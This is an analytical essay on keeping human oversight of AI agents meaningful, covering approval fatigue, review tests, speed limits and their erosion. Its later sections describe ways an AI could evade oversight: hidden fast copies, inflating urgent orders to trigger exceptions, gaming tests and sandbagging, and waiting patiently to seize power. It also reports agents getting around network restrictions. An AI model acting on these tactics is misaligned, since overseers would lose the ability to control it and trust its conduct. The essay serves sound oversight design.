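Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and running software with AI, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless.

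Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this declining attention "approval fatigue".

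Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about a type of command. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the AI proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more autonomy.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, 13.6% is so low that people would have to be several times more careful with their own files for the requests to protect them much.

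Users paid more attention to larger questions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some may have just wanted something different, but they had evidently formed an opinion. This supports Schulman's choice to ask only about consequential actions, since an official is more likely to think about three serious requests a day than three hundred small ones.

### Twice the output, less human review

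In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

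The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Human review did not keep up, which a manager who saw only these figures could miss. The number of requests per reviewer doubled, and the share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a substantive human review, meaning one with a written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number with a substantive human review still rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number without one about quadrupled.

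A stable merge rate is almost no evidence of how good review is, because reviewers who stop looking also let changes through. Reversals are better evidence, but someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse, and they acknowledge that their measures miss slow damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

Their data don't show that individual reviews became worse either. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line. After the company set its target, AI-written requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable requests and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Studies of other projects differ. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people commented more on the work of four out of five AI agents than on human work, whereas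 *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Comment counts don't show how many bad changes got past the reviewers, because measuring that requires knowing which changes were bad.

### Laws that require an overseer

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm without checking whether people can do the job. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. He found that they rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and that most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require. He also argues that such policies make matters worse by giving false reassurance about faulty algorithms and shifting the blame for mistakes to the officials who oversee them.

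Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned. An agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval of this justification. He criticizes oversight in which people judge an algorithm's individual decisions as it makes them, such as when a judge reads a risk score. An AI that works slowly and simply may be easier to oversee, but under Green's approach the city would have to show that people can oversee it before using it.

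Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or override the output and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

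Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Article 14 does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. It sets no test for them to pass. An overseer could also be aware of automation bias but fail to resist it, and so approve a wrong mammogram rating.

Under the delay agreed in 2026, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that buys concrete is probably not on the list, so a city that wants its purchasing reviewers to understand what they approve will have to require that itself.

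### Pausing before other work depends on a decision

The timing of a human review can matter as much as how long people have for it. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, or output per unit of time, from pace, or how that speed is spread over time. Deliberate pacing means adjusting when and how an AI proceeds so that people have real opportunities to oversee it. For example, the AI might pause before carrying out an important decision or wait for a review before starting the next task.

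A city's AI might make Mill Street one-way, then spend the next seven weeks moving two bus stops, retiming four signals and ordering new signs to suit the new direction. If officials review the work only at the end and dislike the one-way street, they have to undo the seven other changes too, so they may accept a street they would have refused at the start. If the AI had paused after proposing the one-way street, officials could have refused it with almost no work to undo. If they approved, the AI could still have made the same eight changes in the same eight weeks, so a limit on average speed wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

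A pause can also come too early. Until someone has counted the traffic on Mill Street, officials can only guess whether the change is sensible. The best time to ask them is after the evidence is ready and before anything else depends on the decision. The purchasing agent's rule forces a pause at that point by barring any proposal from depending on another that is still in its review window.

The idea is still a research agenda. Reichel and colleagues reviewed 20 sources on why people slow down software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature. Most were based on the assumption that developers wrote their own code, so the time they spent writing was also time to think. An AI agent can write the code in minutes, but people still need as long as before to think. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses before decisions with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards,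 but have not yet run a trial. A city that adopted such pauses now would be relying on a plausible argument and should measure whether they help.

### A test for the purchasing office

The purchasing office can test its reviewers by planting faults, much as airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. Someone independent of the AI writes false proposals that look like the AI's own. Some contain an obvious mistake, such as an extra zero in the price. Others contain a fault that reviewers can find only by comparing records, such as an order from a supplier whose owner the city has banned, or two orders that are harmful only together. Some should come with a very persuasive justification. Reviewers know that some proposals are planted, but not which ones. The ledger blocks every planted order, even if someone approves it.

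The office also counts how many genuine proposals reviewers stop, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every fault. It can record the reviewers' reasons and time how long they take to halt an order already in progress.

A second test asks reviewers to predict what the AI will do next. After reading its recent record, they see four plausible proposals and pick the one it is about to make. On forty questions, guessing would produce ten correct answers on average. The questions should come at points where the AI has a real choice, because routine actions, such as a monthly order of printer paper, are easy to predict. A low score suggests that reviewers don't understand what the AI is trying to do. It doesn't prove that the AI is doing anything wrong, because the AI may have found a good option that nobody expected.

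The third test asks people to explain an action they have already approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" of this kind for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and give the people responsible for it too little notice to learn what they should already know. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why it has that design and how it fails. The people being audited can use AI to find and display documents, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they have filled the gap in their understanding. The unit can lose its permission to release anything if it fails repeatedly.

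Nobody appears to have tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits are needed to find at least one failure. If a share *p* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* audits find a failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. Passing 17 audits in a row is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some of the work they audit because it looks suspicious, which finds problems sooner but makes the failure rate harder to estimate.

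The office can now try different speeds, alternating between them daily so that practice doesn't favour one. It continues until reviewers have seen 800 proposals at each speed, including 40 planted ones. The results below are invented.

| Proposals a day | Working days needed | Planted faults stopped | Genuine proposals stopped | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 760 | 14 of 40 |
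| 80 | 10 | 30 of 40 | 27 of 760 | 19 of 40 |
| 50 | 16 | 37 of 40 | 25 of 760 | 27 of 40 |

The office's earlier calculation of reading time allowed 100 proposals a day, but in this example reviewers miss almost half the faults at that speed. Their 14 correct predictions are hardly better than guessing, which would produce at least that many about one time in ten. If the city required reviewers to stop 90% of planted faults, it would have to limit them to 50 proposals a day. *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Willison, 2026) quotes the programmer Mario Zechner, who similarly advises developers to limit the code their AI agents write each day to what they can review.

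Even if reviewers catch 37 of 40 planted faults, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 98%, so the office should keep planting faults after it has set the limit. It should expect reviewers to do worse in ordinary work, because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. It should test them both early and late in the day, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the AI model. It must also keep the results where the AI can't access them, since a list of the faults that reviewers miss would show the AI what it could get past them.

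If reviewers fail at every speed, slowing the AI further may not help. The office could simplify the proposals, give reviewers narrower specialities, or take that kind of decision away from the AI.

### Letting other AI systems follow

If people review this poorly, the city could have a second AI check the first at full speed. Anthropic's experiment strongly supports this. Its automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers refused 143. It also worked equally well late in long sessions. Having a person review the 116 commands it let through would have added very little, because the testers refused only six of them.

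Auto mode also has weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples designed to get past it, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that users review the AI's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment with testers also used only clearly dangerous commands, and a list of forbidden commands can't settle questions such as whether Mill Street should be one-way.

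Someone also has to check the second AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says staff now have no real choice but to use a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced. Since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, adding a third would probably not help much.

People can test the checker at their own pace, however. They can plant a thousand faults for it to find, take a month to study the ones it missed, and compare it with a checker from another company. This is much easier than reading every purchase order. But the result covers only faults that somebody thought to plant, and it would be misleading if the checker recognised the test and behaved differently in ordinary work. That is a practical concern because OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

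The city could let the second AI block any order immediately, because a wrong block usually causes only a delay. It could also let that AI approve routine orders, as long as people kept planting faults and checking a random sample of its approvals. An order with serious consequences would still need an official who could explain it without help from either AI.

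## What the limits cost, and the pressure to lift them

Forgone efficiency is the benefit lost because an AI acts more slowly, on a smaller scale or more simply than it could. For example, if a city's purchasing office cuts its AI agent from 100 proposals a day to 50 so that reviewers catch more faults, it gives up half the agent's output. A city should estimate this loss for each limit, because officials will struggle to defend a limit if they don't know how much benefit it gives up.

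For example, the city would save $480,000 a year if it moved all $6 million of its concrete orders to the supplier that charges 8% less. The cap on a new supplier's share limits these orders to $270,000, which saves only about $23,000. The city therefore forgoes about $38,000 for every month the council takes to approve a larger share. In return, it learns whether the supplier is reliable. If a failed supplier would cost $2 million in stalled roadworks, a month's wait pays for itself when it lowers the chance of failure by about two percentage points.

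### The cost of a pause

Delays are harder to price when they interrupt fast work. Suppose a share *g* of a project must run at human speed and the rest runs *k* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (*g* + (1 − *g*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. The table applies it to a project that would take people 100 weeks.

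| Share at human speed | Speed-up if *k* = 100 | Weeks needed | Speed-up if *k* = 1,000 | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 50 | 2 | 91 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 17 | 6 | 20 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 21 | 5.0 | 20 |

Even a few pauses can greatly delay a project. With *k* at 100, five weeks of human review make the project take six times as long as it would without review. It still finishes 94 weeks sooner than a human team would, so the limit seems well worth accepting to someone who remembers the old way, but very wasteful to someone who compares it with an unrestricted AI. The second comparison gets worse as AI improves. With *k* at 1,000, the same five weeks make the project take about 51 times as long.

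The formula assumes that all other work stops during a review. An AI with other projects can work on those instead, so each project finishes later but the city may complete just as many. This works only while the reviewers have spare time.

A pause can also save work. Reichel and colleagues would weigh the attention and development time it takes against the rework it avoids. Suppose there is a 10% chance that officials would refuse to make Mill Street one-way, and that undoing the work based on that change would take four weeks. Asking first avoids an average of 0.4 weeks of rework, or two working days, so a review that delays the project by less than that saves time on average.

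### Where people already set the pace

Some work runs largely at human speed even when no rule requires it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 software developers to measure what changed after developers adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. Commits (recorded bundles of code changes) rose by up to 180%, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

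The first and last figures aren't quite comparable. The 180% includes agents that work alone on a task. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* notes that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for those agents, because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, coding activity rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

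Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at 0.25 it does so poorly. As an illustration with equal weights on both:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

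If code and human effort both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Doubling both doubles output, but unlimited code with the same human effort raises output by only 26%.

Use was the study's only measure of how good the extra software was. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. Either way, a required review probably sacrifices less here than one would expect from the coding figures, because software use did not rise in step with the amount of code. Even so, a company that wants the full benefit of faster coding will look first for human stages to remove.

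### When delay costs lives

In 2020 the RECOVERY trial in British hospitals found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among Covid patients on ventilators from about 41% to 29%. For every 100 such patients who went without it, roughly 12 died who might have lived, so each week of delay in using the result meant more deaths. But doctors had to follow patients for 28 days to get that result, and no computer could have shortened that wait. The organisers saved time with a simple design that busy hospitals could follow, and had an answer about three months after enrolling the first patient.

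A hospital system can weigh a review in the same units. Suppose an AI proposes a new treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Officials think there is a 90% chance that it works and would save 100 lives a month, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and would kill 1,500 people before anyone noticed. Delaying the treatment for a one-month review would then lose 0.9 × 100 = 90 lives on average. If reviewers would catch a harmful treatment half the time, the review would save 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,500 = 75 lives, fewer than the delay loses. If they would catch it 80% of the time, the review would save 120 lives and be worth having. A second month that raised the detection rate from 80% to 90% would save only 15 more lives and lose another 90.

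The case for delay depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. Waiting can prevent more harm than it causes. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide until its manufacturer supplied better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children, mostly in countries that had approved it.

Officials have a reason to wait too long, though. People blame them for a harmful treatment they approved, but rarely for patients who died while a good one was under review. A hospital could correct for this by publishing the expected harm from each delay next to the reason for it.

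### A race with little to gain

In financial trading, a gain of a few thousandths of a second can be worth a great deal to the trader who makes it, but it has very little value to anyone else. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut that to 8.5 milliseconds, making the cable obsolete.

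Firms pay for such links because related prices do not all change at once. If futures on the S&P 500 index rise in Chicago, offers in New York to sell a fund that follows the same index are briefly too cheap. Fast traders race to buy at the old price before the sellers can cancel. Sellers know they will sometimes lose this race, so they charge everyone slightly more. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit on each unit traded hardly changed. Greater speed had raised the cost of winning these profits without competing them away.

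Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the rule that exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect sealed orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. A trader who is ten microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than a rival would gain from it only when news arrived in the last ten microseconds of a batch, or one ten-thousandth of the time. When several traders saw the same news within a batch, they would have to outbid one another, so the seller would get close to the new price.

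*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates what the race costs, using about nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary trading records show only the winners of a race, but these messages also include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which identify the losers. Each large company's shares had an average of 537 races a day, and the winner typically beat the next trader by 5–10 microseconds. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up around a fifth of trading.

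Aquilina and colleagues calculate that the race for speed costs investors about $5 for every $100,000 traded, and that ending it would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating from one exchange, they estimate that the race is worth about $5 billion a year to its winners across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3–8.4 billion. They say that ordinary households saving for retirement needn't worry about the cost. They also accept that electronic trading as a whole has made trading cheaper, and their evidence counts only against the race over the final microseconds.

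Slowing this race would lose society almost no efficiency, because nobody needs to decide five microseconds sooner whether to build a factory. But it wouldn't help people follow the market either. The US exchange IEX, for example, delays incoming and outgoing orders by only 350 microseconds. IEX claimed that this protects investors from faster traders who act on signs of their orders (Fortune, 2016). While an order waits, IEX can update its record of prices elsewhere, so a fast trader is less likely to reach an outdated offer first. Rival exchanges opposed the plan, but the SEC (2016) approved it and required other trading venues to honour prices subject to such a small delay.

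A blink lasts over a thousand times as long as the IEX delay. The delay changes who wins a trade, but it is too short to help anyone watching follow the trade. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) describes a newer delay with the same kind of purpose, on IEX's options market. It supports a tool meant to protect market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, from trades at outdated prices. A company that says it has slowed its AI should therefore give the delay in seconds and say what a person could do in that time.

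Cities already hold batch auctions at a human pace. When a city opens all the sealed bids for a contract on Friday afternoon, a supplier gains nothing by bidding a millisecond after the announcement, and officials can compare the bids side by side.

### Why limits erode

A limit is hardest to keep when a rival doesn't have one. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman expected pressure to drop his approval rule simply because it would slow things down. If two building firms use AI to prepare bids and only one waits for a person to check each bid, the other can answer more tenders. The firm that checks may make fewer mistakes, but its customers will notice missed deadlines before they notice that.

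Anthropic gave up a voluntary limit under this pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, had included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that promise in a new version, in force from 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

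A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while less careful ones continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same problem and add that investors have bet on speed, citing an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But a promise that lapses when rivals catch up protects the public least when the race is closest and a company is most tempted to cut corners.

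The pledge concerned the development of new models. A city that reviews its concrete orders doesn't face the same competition, because no other city can take over the running of its streets by buying concrete faster. Pressure on a city is more likely to come from suppliers and residents who hear that permits take a day elsewhere. Where firms do compete directly, a limit will last longer if it applies to all of them at once, as a batch auction applies to every trader on an exchange.

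Emergencies make some exceptions necessary, but the exceptions tend to outlast their cause. The national emergency that the United States declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was still in force more than twenty years later. Exceptions also remove the checks that would reveal misuse. In 2020, British government bodies urgently needed masks and gowns, and a normal tender would have taken too long. By the end of July, they had awarded £10.5 billion of pandemic contracts without competition. Some suppliers were put in a high-priority lane, which took referrals from politicians and officials. The National Audit Office later found that about one in ten suppliers in this lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the others. In some cases, the office could find no proper record of why a department had chosen a supplier.

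An AI that gains from speed could make an exception apply more often without breaking any rule. If the purchasing agent is allowed to skip the review window for urgent repairs, it can let stocks of pipe run low until every order is urgent.

Schulman thinks the most serious flaw in his rule is that regulators would face pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Any group whose work AI could take over might ask the government to classify that work as consequential and keep a person in charge of it.

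This makes a limit harder to remove, but it can also give critics a reason to attack it. If reviewers catch nothing and keep their posts only because the rule mentions them, critics can fairly call the rule a jobs programme, and a government may abolish the useful reviews along with the useless ones. A subway conductor may well help passengers in a fire, and a transit agency could test that. The purchasing office can test its reviewers by planting faults in orders. If reviewers of printer-paper orders catch no more than a simple program does, the office should end those reviews and move the people to contracts where they catch faults the program misses.

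### A cap that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the economic case for a speed limit that adjusts over time. In its model, a company decides how widely to deploy a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it can't reverse the deployment. People learn about the technology by doing, because wider use reveals its effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, but waiting delays the benefits.

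An invented example shows the trade-off. A technology has an 80% chance of gaining each city that uses it $1 million a year, and a 20% chance of losing each one $3 million a year. A regulator can start in no cities, ten or a hundred, and expand to a hundred in the second year unless the first year shows losses. The table gives the expected total gain over two years, in millions of dollars, assuming that a year's use in ten cities would show whether the technology brings gains or losses.

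| Cities in the first year | If time alone reveals the truth | If only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | 76 | 76 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |

Starting with ten cities does well in both cases. A company that received all the gains but bore only a third of the losses would prefer to start with a hundred cities, because it would expect to make $120 million, compared with $84 million from starting with ten.

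Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps deployment based on what it has learned so far. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator finds the cap by working out how far it would deploy the technology if it were directly in control.

The first theorem is that, under the model's assumptions, this cap gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns and however eager it is. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than the path it would choose itself. If the company stays below the cap, it does so because it sees a reason for caution. Since the company cares less about harm than society does, that reason should worry society at least as much.

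The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to replace. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later do better to replace them. This addresses one cause of erosion, since a company can't hope that a sensible regulator will later decide to replace the cap. It doesn't address the other causes, because the model has one company and one regulator, with no rival country, lobbying or elections.

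The model is about how fast a technology is scaled up, and several things would have to be true before it applied to an AI's daily conduct:

- The AI's actions would have to be irreversible. A city can restore a signal's old timing the same afternoon, so a cap designed for permanent steps would be too strict.
- A single number would have to describe how far the AI had gone. A share of spending on concrete comes close, but a mixture of permits, bus lanes and contracts does not.
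- The regulator would have to see that number and be able to stop the AI from exceeding it. Hidden copies would defeat the cap.
- The AI would have to want roughly what society wants, only with less concern for harm or a larger share of the gains. An AI with other aims might slow down to hide something, and its caution would then be no comfort.

The last condition is the most doubtful for a very capable AI, and the first theorem depends on it. The model fits a city's decision about how many departments should use an AI better than it fits the AI's choices within one department.

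Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where a limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. In the version of their paper dated 2 June 2026, they also write that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems, which is the kind of news an adaptive cap is meant to respond to.

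### Rules for exceptions

A city will sometimes have to lift some limits, and it should decide how before it is under pressure. The AI should not be able to lift its own limits, and a sensor or a person should confirm that there is an emergency, as with the traffic AI's emergency triggers. The city should also lift only the limit that hinders the response. In a flood, officials may need to skip the review window for sandbags, but they have no reason to switch off the ledger that caps spending.

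The purchasing office could use rules like these:

| Situation | Who may lift a limit | For how long | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst water main | The council, in advance, for listed repairs | Until the agent has spent $20,000 | The ledger and the list of repairs |
| Flood | The duty official, for the review window only | 24 hours; a different official can renew it twice | All limits on money and copies |
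| Tight budget or a faster rival | The council, by public vote | Until a date set in the vote, at most a year away | Every limit the vote doesn't name |

Each exception expires unless someone renews it. Unlike an open-ended exception, this puts the work on those who want to keep it rather than those who want to end it. Competition gets its own row so that nobody can treat it as an emergency. The council may decide that a limit is too burdensome, but it should do so openly and after seeing an estimate of the lost efficiency.

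The city can adapt the record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for decisions at AI laboratories. Before the exception takes effect, the official writes down who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether the city can still stop and undo the actions. Someone later adds what happened. The public sees a summary naming the person who decided, while an independent supervisor keeps the names of those who objected, so that junior employees can speak up safely. In a burst-main repair there may be no time to write anything first, so the ledger records the order and the official completes the entry the next day.

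Rosenbacke and colleagues also point to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. The city could let any reviewer restore a limit immediately, while only the named official could lift it again. Restoring a limit by mistake would delay some orders, but lifting one by mistake might let through hundreds that nobody had read.

The supervisor should count exceptions each month. If urgent orders rise from 3% of the total to 30%, either the city has had far more emergencies or the agent has learned to make orders qualify as urgent. Officials should then examine a sample of those orders and, if the ordinary limit is too tight, vote to change it.

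The city also needs a plan for when an exception ends. During a flood, the agent might open 400 orders, above its usual cap of 250. When the cap returns, the agent should place no new orders until fewer than 250 are open. Reviewers should read the emergency orders first, starting with those the city can still cancel.

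## What slow visible conduct shows about hidden conduct

A city's AI purchasing agent could obey every limit in the ledger for years while a copy of it ran at full speed on a rented server, working out how to get a bad contract past the reviewers. Hidden conduct is anything an AI does outside the places and records that people can observe. Officials see only the slow agent, and they have to decide how much its conduct should change their opinion of what they can't see.

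### How much a slow month is worth

Suppose officials start with a 20% chance that the agent is cheating in secret. An honest agent would look slow in 99% of months, with a rare burst of activity when something goes wrong. A cheating agent would look slow in 95%, because it wants to protect its disguise but sometimes slips. After one slow month, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of cheating:

0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 0.19

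A month of watching has lowered the officials' estimate of the probability that the AI is cheating from 20% to about 19%. The change is small because what they saw is almost as probable if the AI cheats (0.95) as if it complies (0.99). The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, and a ratio of 1 would mean the observation was no evidence at all.

They would learn far more from a visible burst. It happens in 5% of a cheater's months and 1% of an honest agent's, so seeing one would raise the chance of cheating from 20% to 56%. Breaking a limit on visible speed is therefore stronger evidence of cheating than keeping to it is of honesty.

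Whether a long record helps depends on how cheaters slip. If every cheater has a 5% chance of slipping each month, five slow years without a slip reduce the chance that an agent is cheating to about 2%. But the 5% could instead be a careless minority who slip in the first month, while the other cheaters never slip. In that case, a perfect five-year record should raise the officials' suspicion to about 30%, because an honest agent with a 1% chance of a fault each month has only a 55% chance of getting through five years without one.

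### A signal that costs the cheater less

Economists have a standard account of when conduct reveals what someone is like. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In his example, each worker is worth either 1 or 2 to the employer. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else.

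The less productive workers will not study if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive ones will if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, a less productive worker would get 0.5 by studying and a more productive worker would get 1.25, while either would get 1 by not studying. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education in this example makes no one more productive. If education cost both groups *y*/2, everyone would study and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma, because a signal separates two types only if it costs more for the type the observer wants to screen out.

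Slowness tends to fail this test. An honest agent bears the whole cost of acting slowly, but a cheating one can recover part of the lost output through hidden fast work. Let *T* be what the agent gains from being trusted, *F* what it loses by being slow, and *r* the share of that loss a cheater can recover:

an honest agent stays slow if *T* > *F*

a cheating agent stays slow if *T* > *F* × (1 − *r*)

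If slowing down to be trusted is worthwhile for an honest agent, it is also worthwhile for a cheater that can recover part of the loss. For example, if trust is worth 10, slowness loses an agent 6 and a cheater can recover two-thirds of that, the honest agent loses 6 and the cheater loses 2. Demanding more slowness makes this worse. If the loss rose to 11, an honest agent would give up on being trusted, while the cheater would lose less than 4 and carry on. A cheater may also gain more from trust than an honest agent, since it can abuse the trust as well as use it.

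Even a cheater that does no hidden work may be able to wait. If it expects to seize something valuable in ten years and discounts the future by 20% a year, the prize is worth only 11% of its full value to it today, so it may grab something smaller now. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the prize is still worth about 90%. A long slow period therefore exposes impatient cheaters but leaves patient ones in place, with more responsibility than they had at the start.

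### Where restraint does say something

An agent's restraint is better evidence of its aims when waiting causes a loss that the agent can't make up in secret. Suppose an agent's only aim were to cut a city's spending on concrete as fast as possible. Each month it waited for the council to approve a larger share for the cheaper supplier, the city would pay more than it needed to, and a hidden copy of the agent couldn't recover that money by thinking faster. If officials see an agent wait anyway, they can reject the theory that it cares only about immediate savings.

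Officials still do not know whether the agent behaves well mainly because it respects the council's authority or because it wants the much larger budget that a trusted agent would get next year. Telling the agent that another company's model will replace it on 1 March can help distinguish these motives a little. A patient cheater would then have less reason to wait, so good conduct in February is stronger evidence of respect for the council's authority than good conduct the year before. This doesn't work if the agent doesn't believe the date or expects its replacement to pursue the same aims.

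A long record can also change the agent's incentives, even if it reveals little about its character. Spence left this out on purpose, because most job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. A purchasing agent deals with the same officials every day. After five good years it may control several departments' budgets, and it would lose all of them if officials caught it cheating. Self-interest alone then keeps it honest if:

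gain from a breach < chance of being caught × value of continued trust

If continued trust is worth $10 million to the AI and a breach has a 50% chance of being caught, the breach pays only if it is worth more than $5 million. If the chance is 2%, it pays if it is worth more than $200,000. So a valuable reputation protects the city well against breaches that would show up in the ledger, but poorly against hidden ones unless someone is looking for them. It offers no protection once the AI no longer needs people's cooperation.

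### Conduct during a test

Volkswagen had a valuable reputation and cheated for years, presumably because it did not expect anyone to find out. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. On the road, the models with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the vehicle's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

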